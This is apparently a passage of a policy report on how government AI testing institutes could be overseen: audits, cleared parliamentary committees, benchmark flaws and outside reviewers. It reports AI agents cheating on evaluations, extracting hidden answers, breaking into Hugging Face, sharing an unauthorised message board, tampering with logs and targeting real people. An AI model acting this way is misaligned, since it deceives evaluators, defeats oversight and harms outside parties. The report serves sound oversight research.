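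Ernst & Young examined whether Huawei could influence its inspectors. An independence audit of AISI and CAISI would also have to examine pressure from their own governments, since it could come from there as well as from developers. Auditors would need to see drafts and any unreleased reports, and to check that the model a developer submitted for testing was the one it later sold.

It would be hard to give AI developers seats on an oversight board, as Huawei had. The Huawei centre tested one company's products, whereas AISI and CAISI test models from competing companies, and OpenAI should not see Anthropic's results. The Huawei board had a similar problem with its phone companies, so it asked them to withdraw from discussions in which they had a commercial interest, and its secretariat kept each one's sensitive information from the others. It would be simpler to leave developers off an AI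 board and give each a short, fixed time to comment on findings about its own models, without a veto.

A yearly report would often describe models that companies had already replaced. The board could publish figures every quarter instead, including how many models the evaluator had tested in each field, how many had serious faults and how many of those the developers had fixed. The board need not be expensive, since the Huawei board met only twice between its 2017 and 2018 reports.

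An AI board would need a firmer legal basis than the Huawei board had. That board rested on an agreement, not a statute, and Huawei accepted it to keep its British customers and win others abroad. If an AI board were also set up by agreement, a minister who disliked its findings could abolish it. In the United States, Congress could add the board, and a duty to publish its reports, to the bill that would put CAISI into law. Even before such a board exists, AISI and CAISI could follow the Huawei board's practice of stating in each report whether the government had received a longer version.

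## Legislators with access to secrets

The board that oversaw the Huawei test centre existed largely because the British parliamentarians on the Intelligence and Security Committee had criticised the centre in 2013. Committee members can read classified material, question the intelligence agencies in private and publish their views on the answers. A committee or person with such access is a cleared overseer. Britain and the United States both have cleared committees to oversee those agencies, but none of them covers AISI or CAISI.

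### The British committee

The committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they elect their own chair. In 2020 they chose Julian Lewis over Prime Minister Boris Johnson's preferred candidate, and the Conservatives expelled Lewis from their parliamentary party.

Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the intelligence agencies must give the committee the information it requests unless a minister refuses. The committee can't force a witness to appear. When a parliamentarian asked the government in February 2026 to add that power, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the Act was designed to give the committee the access it needs, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

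The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes how the committee publishes its reports. The agencies first check the facts and ask for redactions, and the committee makes them show what harm each passage would do. If the committee rejects a request and the agency still expects serious damage, the head of the agency has to argue the case in person. The report then goes to the prime minister, and the committee can't publish it until he is satisfied that nothing left in it would harm the agencies' work. Three asterisks mark each cut, so readers know where text is missing.

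This procedure gives the prime minister a good deal of control over timing. Johnson received the committee's report on Russia in October 2019 but did not clear it before the December election, and it came out the following July. The committee finished a report on Iran in November 2023, but the checks were still under way in March 2025, partly because there was no committee for more than six months around the 2024 election. Developers can release and replace several generations of AI models in that time.

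The House of Commons has also used the committee to judge whether material should be withheld. In February 2026 the House demanded government papers about Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington. The committee agreed a process with the Cabinet Office for considering those papers. On 5 March it examined a document with a proposed redaction and ruled that the redaction should be made, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee (2026). A similar arrangement would suit disputes over AISI's unpublished results. Cleared members could read the disputed passage and tell Parliament whether the government had a good reason to withhold it.

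Legislators given secret material would need people who understood it. In 2013 ministers agreed that the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee should have about 15 staff and £1.84 million a year. By the 2024–25 financial year the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine staff and £1.425 million, while the organisations the committee oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than they had a decade earlier. The committee wrote that it could not bring in subject experts with so few staff. Its chairman, Lord Beamish, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the budget had since gone up, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026).

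The Cabinet Office also employs the committee's staff, even though the committee oversees parts of that department. In its annual report, the committee complained of "continued interference" and said it wanted an independent office. Beamish said talks about moving the staff out were still under way. This matters more now that AISI is also part of the Cabinet Office, because anyone the committee sent to examine AISI might have the same employer as the people they were examining.

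### The congressional committees

Each chamber of Congress has an intelligence committee, created in the 1970s after investigations exposed abuses by the CIA and the FBI. Party leaders choose the members and can do so for partisan reasons. In 2023 the Speaker of the House, Kevin McCarthy, refused to reappoint Adam Schiff to the House committee, which Schiff had previously chaired.

The US president must by law keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities, but can tell only eight congressional leaders about the most sensitive covert operations. The committees can issue subpoenas and help set the agencies' budgets, which gives them more leverage than their British counterpart has. Their elected members do not need security clearances, but their staff do. The Senate committee has also used a panel of outside technical advisers.

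The congressional committees have more control over publication as well. Each can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full chamber can decide. They normally negotiate releases with the agencies, but in 2018 the House committee used this power to publish a Republican memo accusing the FBI of misusing its surveillance powers against a former Trump adviser. The FBI warned that the memo left out important facts, but President Trump did not object to its release. The power to publish without an agency's consent makes it harder for officials to hide a finding, but it also lets politicians release only the part of a secret that helps them.

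### Who can look into the AI testers

The Intelligence and Security Committee does not list AISI among the bodies it oversees. Its list includes MI5, MI6, GCHQ, the military's intelligence and cyber units, and two units of the Cabinet Office. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office does not add it to the list, and such a move may change little. The government moved the Investment Security Unit, which advises on the security risks of foreign takeovers, into the National Security Secretariat, one of the two Cabinet Office units on the list. But it left scrutiny of the unit to the Commons business committee, which can't routinely handle classified documents.

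The committee has complained about this kind of gap for years. In 2012 a minister promised Parliament that the committee would oversee "substantively all" of central government's intelligence and security work. From 2018 the government spread that work across ordinary departments under a policy called the Fusion Doctrine. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2022) named the Investment Security Unit and a telecoms security team among the units it could not examine. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2023) accused the government of preventing effective scrutiny "in direct contravention of commitments given to Parliament".

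Adding AISI would not need a new law, because the list is in a memorandum between the committee and the prime minister. Ministers added the National Cyber Force by letter in 2020. Until they add AISI, the committee can examine the institute's secrets only through its oversight of GCHQ, for example by asking about work that AISI shares with the National Cyber Security Centre.

Other parliamentarians have questioned AISI in public. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had already obtained the explanation about Mythos 5.1, heard from the institute again on 13 October 2026, after former OpenAI and Anthropic employees and representatives of four developers (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The next month its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to new models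 before release. The committee wants a separate regulator with legal powers. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, had written to Narayan about the attack on Hugging Face and told him that she intended to publish his reply (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The public can follow all of this, but these committees cannot pursue questions that require classified answers.

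CAISI is in a similar position because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which American law does not count as part of the intelligence community. The intelligence committees do oversee the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models fall under the classified process in the June executive order.

| Body | Part in AI testing | Main legislative overseers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tests models | Commons business and science committees, in practice |
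| GCHQ | Shares some of AISI's work | Intelligence and Security Committee |
| CAISI | Tests models | House Science and Senate Commerce committees |
| National Security Agency | Decides which models are covered | House and Senate intelligence committees |

Congressional committees other than the intelligence committees can receive classified briefings if the administration agrees, so the gap is narrower in the United States than in Britain. It could widen if CAISI's senior officials move to the White House, as reported in October, because presidents have long resisted letting their advisers testify.

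### The senators' request for two answers

On 3 August 2026 five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration to explain how it decides to restrict advanced AI models. Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the group, sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Mark Warner is its vice-chair. The other three were Schiff, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. The group's letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) went to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios. The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

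This is a sensible way to ask about a secret. The public would learn the rules from the unclassified part and know that an annex existed, and the senators could read the basis for those rules in the annex.

The senators asked nine questions, including which officials evaluate a model's risk, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from an ability that makes a model too dangerous. They also asked what law officials would be using if they privately told a company to change its model and hinted that refusal could lead to export controls, and whether officials keep the records that freedom-of-information law depends on. An investigator checking whether anyone had pressured a developer would start with those records.

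Much of the senators' letter is about competition with China. They warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if Washington could cut off American ones without notice. They did not ask for test results or a list of tested models, so a full answer would have revealed more about the government's decisions than about the tests behind them.

The deadline passed in early September, and no reply is publicly known. The senators could have received a classified answer privately, but the unclassified part was meant for the public. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the day after the senators wrote, officials told companies about plans for a public event to promote the unpublished testing framework. Like the House Democrats who asked about CAISI's missing reports, the five senators were in the minority and could not compel an answer.

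Some Republicans also wanted more information. Two days after the Democrats' letter, Jim Banks wrote to the treasury secretary about federal oversight of unreleased AI models, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

### A bill to report test results to Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing programme as a more reliable source of information. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would make the Department of Energy set it up within 90 days. Anyone who developed a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

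The department would offer "standardized and classified" tests of whether a model might escape control, deceive its operators or help a foreign enemy. It would give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent regulation, including a summary and analysis of the test outcomes, and it would update the plan at least once a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

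The bill would solve the problem of voluntary access, but it would leave Congress with less information than its sponsors may hope for. The department would have to report trends and risks, but not each model's score, so a summary could obscure one company's bad result, as AISI's trends report can. The bill also doesn't name a committee to receive the full records or require the department to publish anything. A developer would have to submit its model for testing but could release it even if it did terribly, and Congress might learn of the result months later.

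The bill had made little progress. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, where the bill is pending, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her influence might get the bill considered but that industry opposition could still stop it. The tracking sites give conflicting accounts of what happened next. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no action after the first day in a copy from June, while The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* had listed hearings in a different committee, Homeland Security. Neither showed a vote. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

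### What the Senate found in the CIA's files

The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on CIA detention is good evidence that overseers with security clearances can check an agency's claims. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used methods such as waterboarding, which simulates drowning. It defended the programme by saying the interrogations had produced intelligence that saved lives. Outsiders could not check this claim because the evidence was classified.

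From 2009 the committee's staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. They compared the 20 successes that the CIA most often credited to harsh interrogation with the agency's own cables and reports, and concluded that the CIA's account of each was wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases the interrogations had nothing to do with the success, and in others the agency already had the information or could have got it elsewhere. The staff also found that the CIA had treated prisoners more brutally than it had told policymakers.

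In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, with dates, quotations and thousands of footnotes. The CIA published a reply admitting serious mistakes but maintaining that the interrogations had yielded useful intelligence. Republican members objected that the staff had not interviewed CIA officers. Readers could now follow a detailed argument about files they had not seen.

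The committee's success would be hard to repeat. The CIA had briefed its leaders in 2002, after the harsh interrogations began, but most members did not learn of them until 2006, hours before President Bush told the country. During the investigation, CIA employees improperly searched computer files that the committee's staff were using. The full study, more than 6,700 pages long, is still classified. Cleared staff could apply the committee's method to AI testing. They could take the claims that an evaluator makes most often, such as that companies fix the faults it finds, and check a sample of them against the records.

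### What the committees knew about phone records

In June 2013 *The Guardian* revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls, including the numbers and times but not what anyone said. The intelligence committees already knew because the government had briefed them. A secret court had approved the collection since 2006 under a law that let investigators obtain "relevant" business records. The public could read the law but not the court's ruling that nearly everyone's calls were relevant.

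Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate committee, thought this was wrong. In 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had interpreted the law, but the secrecy rules stopped him from explaining what he meant. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was false but did not contradict it in public, and Americans learned it was false three months later from documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

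Other legislators knew less. The Justice Department prepared a classified paper to inform all of Congress before it renewed the law in 2011, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised the collection, and Congress ended the programme that year.

More access would not have prevented this failure, since most of the members who knew about the programme supported it. Wyden had access but could only hint in public at what he knew. A committee overseeing AI tests could avoid this difficulty by agreeing beforehand on a few things that any member may say publicly. These might include how many completed reports the evaluator has not published, and whether the member thinks the evaluator has misled the public about a released model.

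### Three views of secret oversight

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the underlying dilemma in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens can't hold officials to account for what they can't see, but some policies that citizens want would fail if officials carried them out in the open. Thompson argues that a government may keep something secret if it has justified doing so in an open process. It isn't enough for officials to decide among themselves that the public would agree. For example, legislators can openly debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without telling drivers where the cars are.

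Thompson's view would allow a good deal of secrecy about AI tests. If Parliament openly approved a rule that AISI withholds working attack methods and publishes everything else within three months of a model's release, the secrecy would be legitimate even if no outsider saw the methods. The White House's testing framework fails this standard because its rules are secret. The collection of phone records also failed it, because Congress debated the law's wording in public while the interpretation that mattered stayed classified.

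Rahul Sagar is less hopeful in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). Citizens can settle the rule through public debate, but they can't tell from it whether officials are following the rule. Someone has to look at the individual secrets, and that person also has to work in secret, so citizens can't tell whether their overseer is careful, lazy, partisan or too friendly with the agency. Letting overseers publish whatever they like doesn't solve the problem, because they might abuse that power too. Sagar thinks unauthorised leaks are often the most effective check, but he doesn't find them very reassuring, because leakers and journalists have their own motives, which the public may also be unable to judge.

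The 2018 memo on the FBI supports Sagar, and the silence about phone records supports him even more. The report on CIA detention partly answers him. Its readers did not have to trust the committee completely, because the committee had published its reasoning and the CIA had a strong incentive to point out errors. But they could judge the committee only because much of the material eventually became public.

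In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind. In his view, government power is acceptable only if citizens can effectively contest it. To do that, they need to know the grounds for a decision, have some way to object, and get a proper hearing from a body that can change the outcome. Pettit thinks some complaints are better handled away from the pressures of popular politics, so a closed tribunal could satisfy him.

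On this view, an honest and diligent committee is not enough if the people affected can't make it investigate. The Intelligence and Security Committee chooses its own subjects, so a hospital that feared AISI had missed a flaw in the hospital's software could not force an inquiry. Britain's Information Commissioner comes closer to what Pettit wants because anyone refused a record can start an inquiry, though a hospital that does not know a test took place would have no refusal to complain about.

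### Who watches the overseers?

If Parliament put AISI under the Intelligence and Security Committee, the public would have to trust the committee. An auditor could check the committee's work, but the auditor would have to see the same secrets, so the public would have to trust the auditor. Adding more auditors would not solve this problem, because nobody would check the last one.

One reply is to have rival overseers watch one another, so that none goes unwatched. Suppose, with invented figures, that three overseers would each miss or ignore 40% of the findings that officials wrongly suppress. If they fail independently, all three will fail in only 6.4% of cases (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if they all rely on the same briefing from the evaluator, a misleading one will fool them all, and the figure could stay close to 40%. Two committees, two parties and a court watched the phone-records programme,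 but they worked largely from the government's account, and most of them agreed with it. Overseers of AI tests would therefore need their own access to the files, and at least one should have something to gain from finding a fault. It would help to have an opposition politician as chair.

Delayed publication deals with the regress by eventually letting the public judge both the evaluator and the overseer. A committee that expects its files to become public in two years has a reason to do its job properly now. This approach suits AI tests better than most intelligence work because many of their secrets quickly become outdated, though some biological results would have to stay secret much longer. It also depends on officials keeping the records. The CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations in 2005, so they can never be released.

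Staff can also alert legislators, because they know first-hand what happened. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules. Former employees of AI companies had told it about contracts and financial incentives that discourage people from speaking up, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The evaluators' own staff also need a safe way to raise concerns. British whistleblowing law covers civil servants, but it doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, as a leak of classified test results could be. An AISI employee who thought that a minister had suppressed such a result would need someone they could lawfully tell, and the Intelligence and Security Committee would be an obvious choice if its remit allowed.

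American intelligence staff can already take urgent complaints to the congressional committees through an inspector general, an internal watchdog. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general told the House committee that the complaint existed but not what it contained. The committee demanded the complaint and received it within about three weeks. A tester could use a similar route to report that a finding was missing without revealing what it was.

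## Outside checks on the quality of the tests

A legislator with security clearance can find out that an institute finished a report and who held it back, but few legislators could tell from the file whether the test was any good. Judging that takes specialists who can read the tasks, rerun some of them and spot a wrong answer in the marking scheme. They would probably find something to correct, since in 2026 specialists discovered serious faults in three respected public tests that many experts had used for months or years.

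### Faults in respected public tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source software. A model reads a bug description and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI produced the set in 2024 by having three engineers independently check each of 1,699 candidate problems. Developers then quoted scores on it when they released new models.

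OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Most often, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One problem's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

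The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI chose to check, which were ones a model kept failing. The faulty ones number about 82, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every other problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so the best models, at 80.9%, were much closer to the practical maximum than their scores suggested. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could recall details of some problems or solutions from its training. The company had a commercial interest in explaining why scores had stalled, but it was also criticising a test it had helped create.

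OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so loose that an incomplete repair could pass. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, although only about 70% were sound, so at least ten points of its score must have come from broken tasks.

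FrontierMath is closer to a government test because most of its problems are private. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed it with more than 60 mathematicians. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that experts had reviewed every problem, and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI later assumed an error rate of 10%, which it considered conservative. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

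These percentages are not directly comparable, since the set had grown and some of the errors may have been minor. Still, competent people had checked a sample and badly underestimated how common errors were. Because the test was private, outsiders had little chance of finding them. OpenAI, which paid for much of FrontierMath and whose models took the test, could see most of the questions and answers, even though the public could not.

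AISI's and CAISI's tests may not have the same faults, since the two institutes write many of their own tasks. But CAISI used SWE-bench Verified in its September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with American models. Because it named the test, readers can now give that result less weight. If CAISI had published only an overall verdict, readers would not know that anything needed correcting.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI admitted that staff had set up one of its own hacking exercises wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The institute noticed partly because the model tried so hard to cheat that it set off a security alert. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before publishing results on models' abilities, to make sure that cheating has not inflated them. That is a sensible precaution, though outsiders have only AISI's word for how thoroughly it does this.

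A broken task is particularly worrying in a test of dangerous abilities, because the model's developer may never complain about it. A developer has good reason to object when a coding test wrongly fails a good repair, since it loses a selling point. But if a hacking test wrongly fails a successful attack, the model looks safer than it is, and the developer has little reason to look for the mistake. An outside reviewer of a private test should therefore start with the tasks that models failed.

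### Results that depend on one choice

Even a test with no broken tasks can produce very different results depending on how the evaluator scores it. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to treat such attempts.

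| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. Someone who heard only that an independent group had tested Sol and found it below the danger level would naturally assume that the conclusion came from the group's own test.

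The computing power that testers allow can also change the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported in July 2026 that low limits make models look less dangerous than they are. AISI measured these limits in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million, the leading models' estimated time horizon on hacking tasks rose from roughly two hours to 14. AISI used a stricter definition of time horizon than METR, requiring success 80% of the time. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

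"The model could not complete the attack" is a useful finding only if the evaluator also states the budget. A criminal gang might stop after spending a few hundred pounds, but a foreign intelligence service would not. AISI recommends publishing a curve that shows how success changes with the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a minimum. A flat curve is harder to interpret. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that extra computing power may not help, or the rules of the test may prevent the model from using it.

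AISI deserves some credit for this finding, because it cast doubt on AISI's own earlier estimate, made with the lower budget, of how fast hacking abilities were growing. The finding also shows how much a short method statement can reveal. An evaluator can publish its token limit and its rule on cheating even if it keeps every task secret, because neither would help anyone attack a computer.

### A reviewer who reads the redactions

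Anthropic has let an outsider check the confidential parts of a safety report. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The public version left out some of their evidence because it was confidential.

Anthropic chose METR to review its sabotage risk report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied drafts with and without the redactions, along with other material. METR also interviewed an Anthropic employee to check some of the claims. It thought the redactions were justified and agreed with the company's assessment of the risk. Anthropic released the review with its report, but because METR agreed with the company, the case doesn't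 show how Anthropic would have handled a hostile review.

METR has since developed the method. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, it judged the redactions against four stated criteria and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see. For another report, it read five passages missing from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

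AISI could use this method almost unchanged. An outside reviewer would read the full record of a test and publish a short statement on how many passages AISI had withheld, whether each omission was reasonable, and whether any withheld passage contradicted the published conclusion. The public would still not see the passages, but AISI would no longer be the only one to judge them.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why such a reviewer should be careful about the contract it signs. OpenAI gave METR access to two versions of the model, including one with fewer safeguards, and to the model's unedited written reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it reported that their review did not change its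 conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR had accepted similar terms for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These terms would be easy to improve. The agreement could give the company a fixed time to identify trade secrets and dangerous details, and bar it from objecting to anything else. A reviewer of AISI or CAISI would need the same protection from ministers and White House officials.

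### Six days at OpenAI

In August 2026, three outside investigators examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, during a test that went badly wrong. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days.

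In that short time the investigators learned a good deal about the test itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, agents working on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym found a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared an unauthorised message board. Scores from this exercise would have been close to worthless, and the agents had also tried to tamper with the logs that might have revealed why.

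OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It could redact the report, although the investigators said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That statement is useful because it tells readers how much the cuts matter without revealing what they contain. Greenblatt adds that OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists a longer period, starting on 26 June. The dates matter because investigators limited to certain weeks can describe those weeks accurately and still miss the same behaviour a month earlier.

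OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted what the company had still not disclosed. METR later asked for much more access in future investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also suggested that a narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

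Nobody outside government published a comparable review of AISI's own incident that July, when its agents targeted real people. AISI could have cheaply shown that its account was complete by inviting two or three specialists to read the logs for a week. It still could if it has kept the logs.

### Testing together and testing again

National institutes can also check one another. AISI and CAISI have jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3. In July 2025 AISI announced a larger joint exercise on AI agents, covering fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes belong to a network of ten members (nine countries and the European Union) that has shifted its focus from AI safety in general to the science of measurement.

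Two institutes working together may notice mistakes that one would miss, and their staff can discuss sensitive tasks that neither would show to a university. But each institute chooses its partner, and both must normally agree to a joint report, so either government can probably delay it. The partners may also make the same mistake if they use the same tasks. UK AISI and CAISI published one set of findings in their assessment of Kimi K3, so readers can't tell whether the two teams disagreed.

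Having a second team repeat the work separately is more informative. AISI did something close to this with Irregular, a private AI security company, before publishing its larger study of computing budgets. AISI limited the number of tokens, while Irregular limited the number of turns a model could take. Both found that bigger budgets helped, and that newer models benefited more than older ones. Since the teams measured the budget in different ways, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one set-up. But their agreement doesn't show whether the hacking tasks were good, and Irregular was a partner in the research rather than an inspector.

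An inspector would not need to repeat everything. Suppose that a share *r* of an evaluator's tasks are broken, and that the inspector recognises a broken task with probability *d*. If the inspector picks *n* tasks at random from a large collection, the chance of finding at least one broken task is

1 − (1 − *rd*)^*n*.

Imagine that 10% of the tasks are broken and the inspector examines 30.

| Chance of recognising a broken task | Chance of finding at least one |
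|---|---|
| 100% | 96% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 12% | 30% |

A perfect inspector would almost certainly find a broken task after reading only 30, while a careless one would probably find none and might declare the whole collection sound. The last row is plausible, because the first random check of FrontierMath found errors in 5% of problems, about 12% of the share that Epoch AI eventually corrected. An inspector could estimate *d* by having a colleague hide deliberately broken tasks in the sample and counting how many the inspection catches.

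The inspector must also choose the sample. If the evaluator supplies 30 tasks that it has already checked, the formula does not apply. The two should agree beforehand that the inspector will publish the number of tasks examined and the number found to be broken. Otherwise an evaluator could commission an inspection and withhold a result it disliked.

### Reporting standards

An inspector's job is easier if evaluators record the same things in the same way. To encourage this for chemical and biological tests, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM in 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer following the standard explains which threat a test relates to, how the test was built and scored, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, how people performed on the same tasks, and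 how the results affected the developer's decisions.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for companies' model reports, but it would suit a government institute just as well. AISI publishes less about named models in biology than in any other field. It could answer most of STREAM's questions without publishing any test questions. For example, it could state the level of training of the specialists who set the human baseline. If an answer was too sensitive to publish, AISI could leave the item blank and say so, so that readers could distinguish a deliberate omission from a step the testers forgot.

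*Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, the network of national institutes, recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, mark every model's answers by the same criteria, compare automatic marking with human judgments on a sample, and record each change to the test and its effect. These records would help a reviewer tell whether an evaluator had adjusted a test until it gave a convenient result.

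The guide covers only automated tests, mainly those using existing question sets. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents and studies of how much a model helps people, which make up much of AISI's most important work. It refers readers elsewhere for advice on testing agents, which the network plans to give more attention next. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results. The institutes wrote it to support private evaluators, so it doesn't commit the institutes to any way of running or reporting their own tests.

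The Canadian institute has addressed secrecy more directly. In an article that AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises, it argued that testers should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold dangerous data and techniques for breaking safeguards. This would be summary disclosure that includes the method.

A reporting standard costs little and doesn't require a company's permission. But under the standard alone, nobody chooses a reviewer, sees confidential files or checks that the answers are true, so a fully completed form could still contain many errors. The standard is most useful when somebody with access to the underlying records compares them with the completed form.

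### Proposals for a standing reviewer

Most of these checks took place because a company or an institute invited them. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a more permanent arrangement, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies. Joining would be voluntary, and companies that joined would pay fees into a common fund. The government would oversee the auditors.

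The best part of this plan is that the clearinghouse would assign the auditors. Anthropic picked METR, and OpenAI decided who could enter its offices. Even an honest auditor knows that a company can choose somebody else next time. If the clearinghouse chose the auditors and paid them from a common fund, an auditor who upset one company would still get work. But a company that disliked the results could leave as long as membership was optional.

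Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they believe recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too. An administration that wanted to influence the findings could pressure the officials who accredit or assign auditors, much as it could pressure CAISI. Fixed terms for those officials, and a published record of who was assigned to which audit and why, would make such pressure easier to notice.

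Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his colleagues made a broader proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. They want auditors with deep access to private information to check AI companies' safety and security claims. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to catch a company actively trying to deceive the auditor. These levels help because "independent review" can mean anything from a week of reading documents to a year of unrestricted access.

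Both plans are about auditing companies, so neither would by itself show the public whether AISI or CAISI was doing good work. A legislature could adapt them by keeping a list of qualified reviewers and having an officer outside the executive assign one to each institute for a fixed period. Each year the reviewer would pick a few tests at random, examine the tasks and transcripts, and publish a conclusion with an assurance level, which no reviewer did for the Huawei centre.

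### Money, experts and leaks

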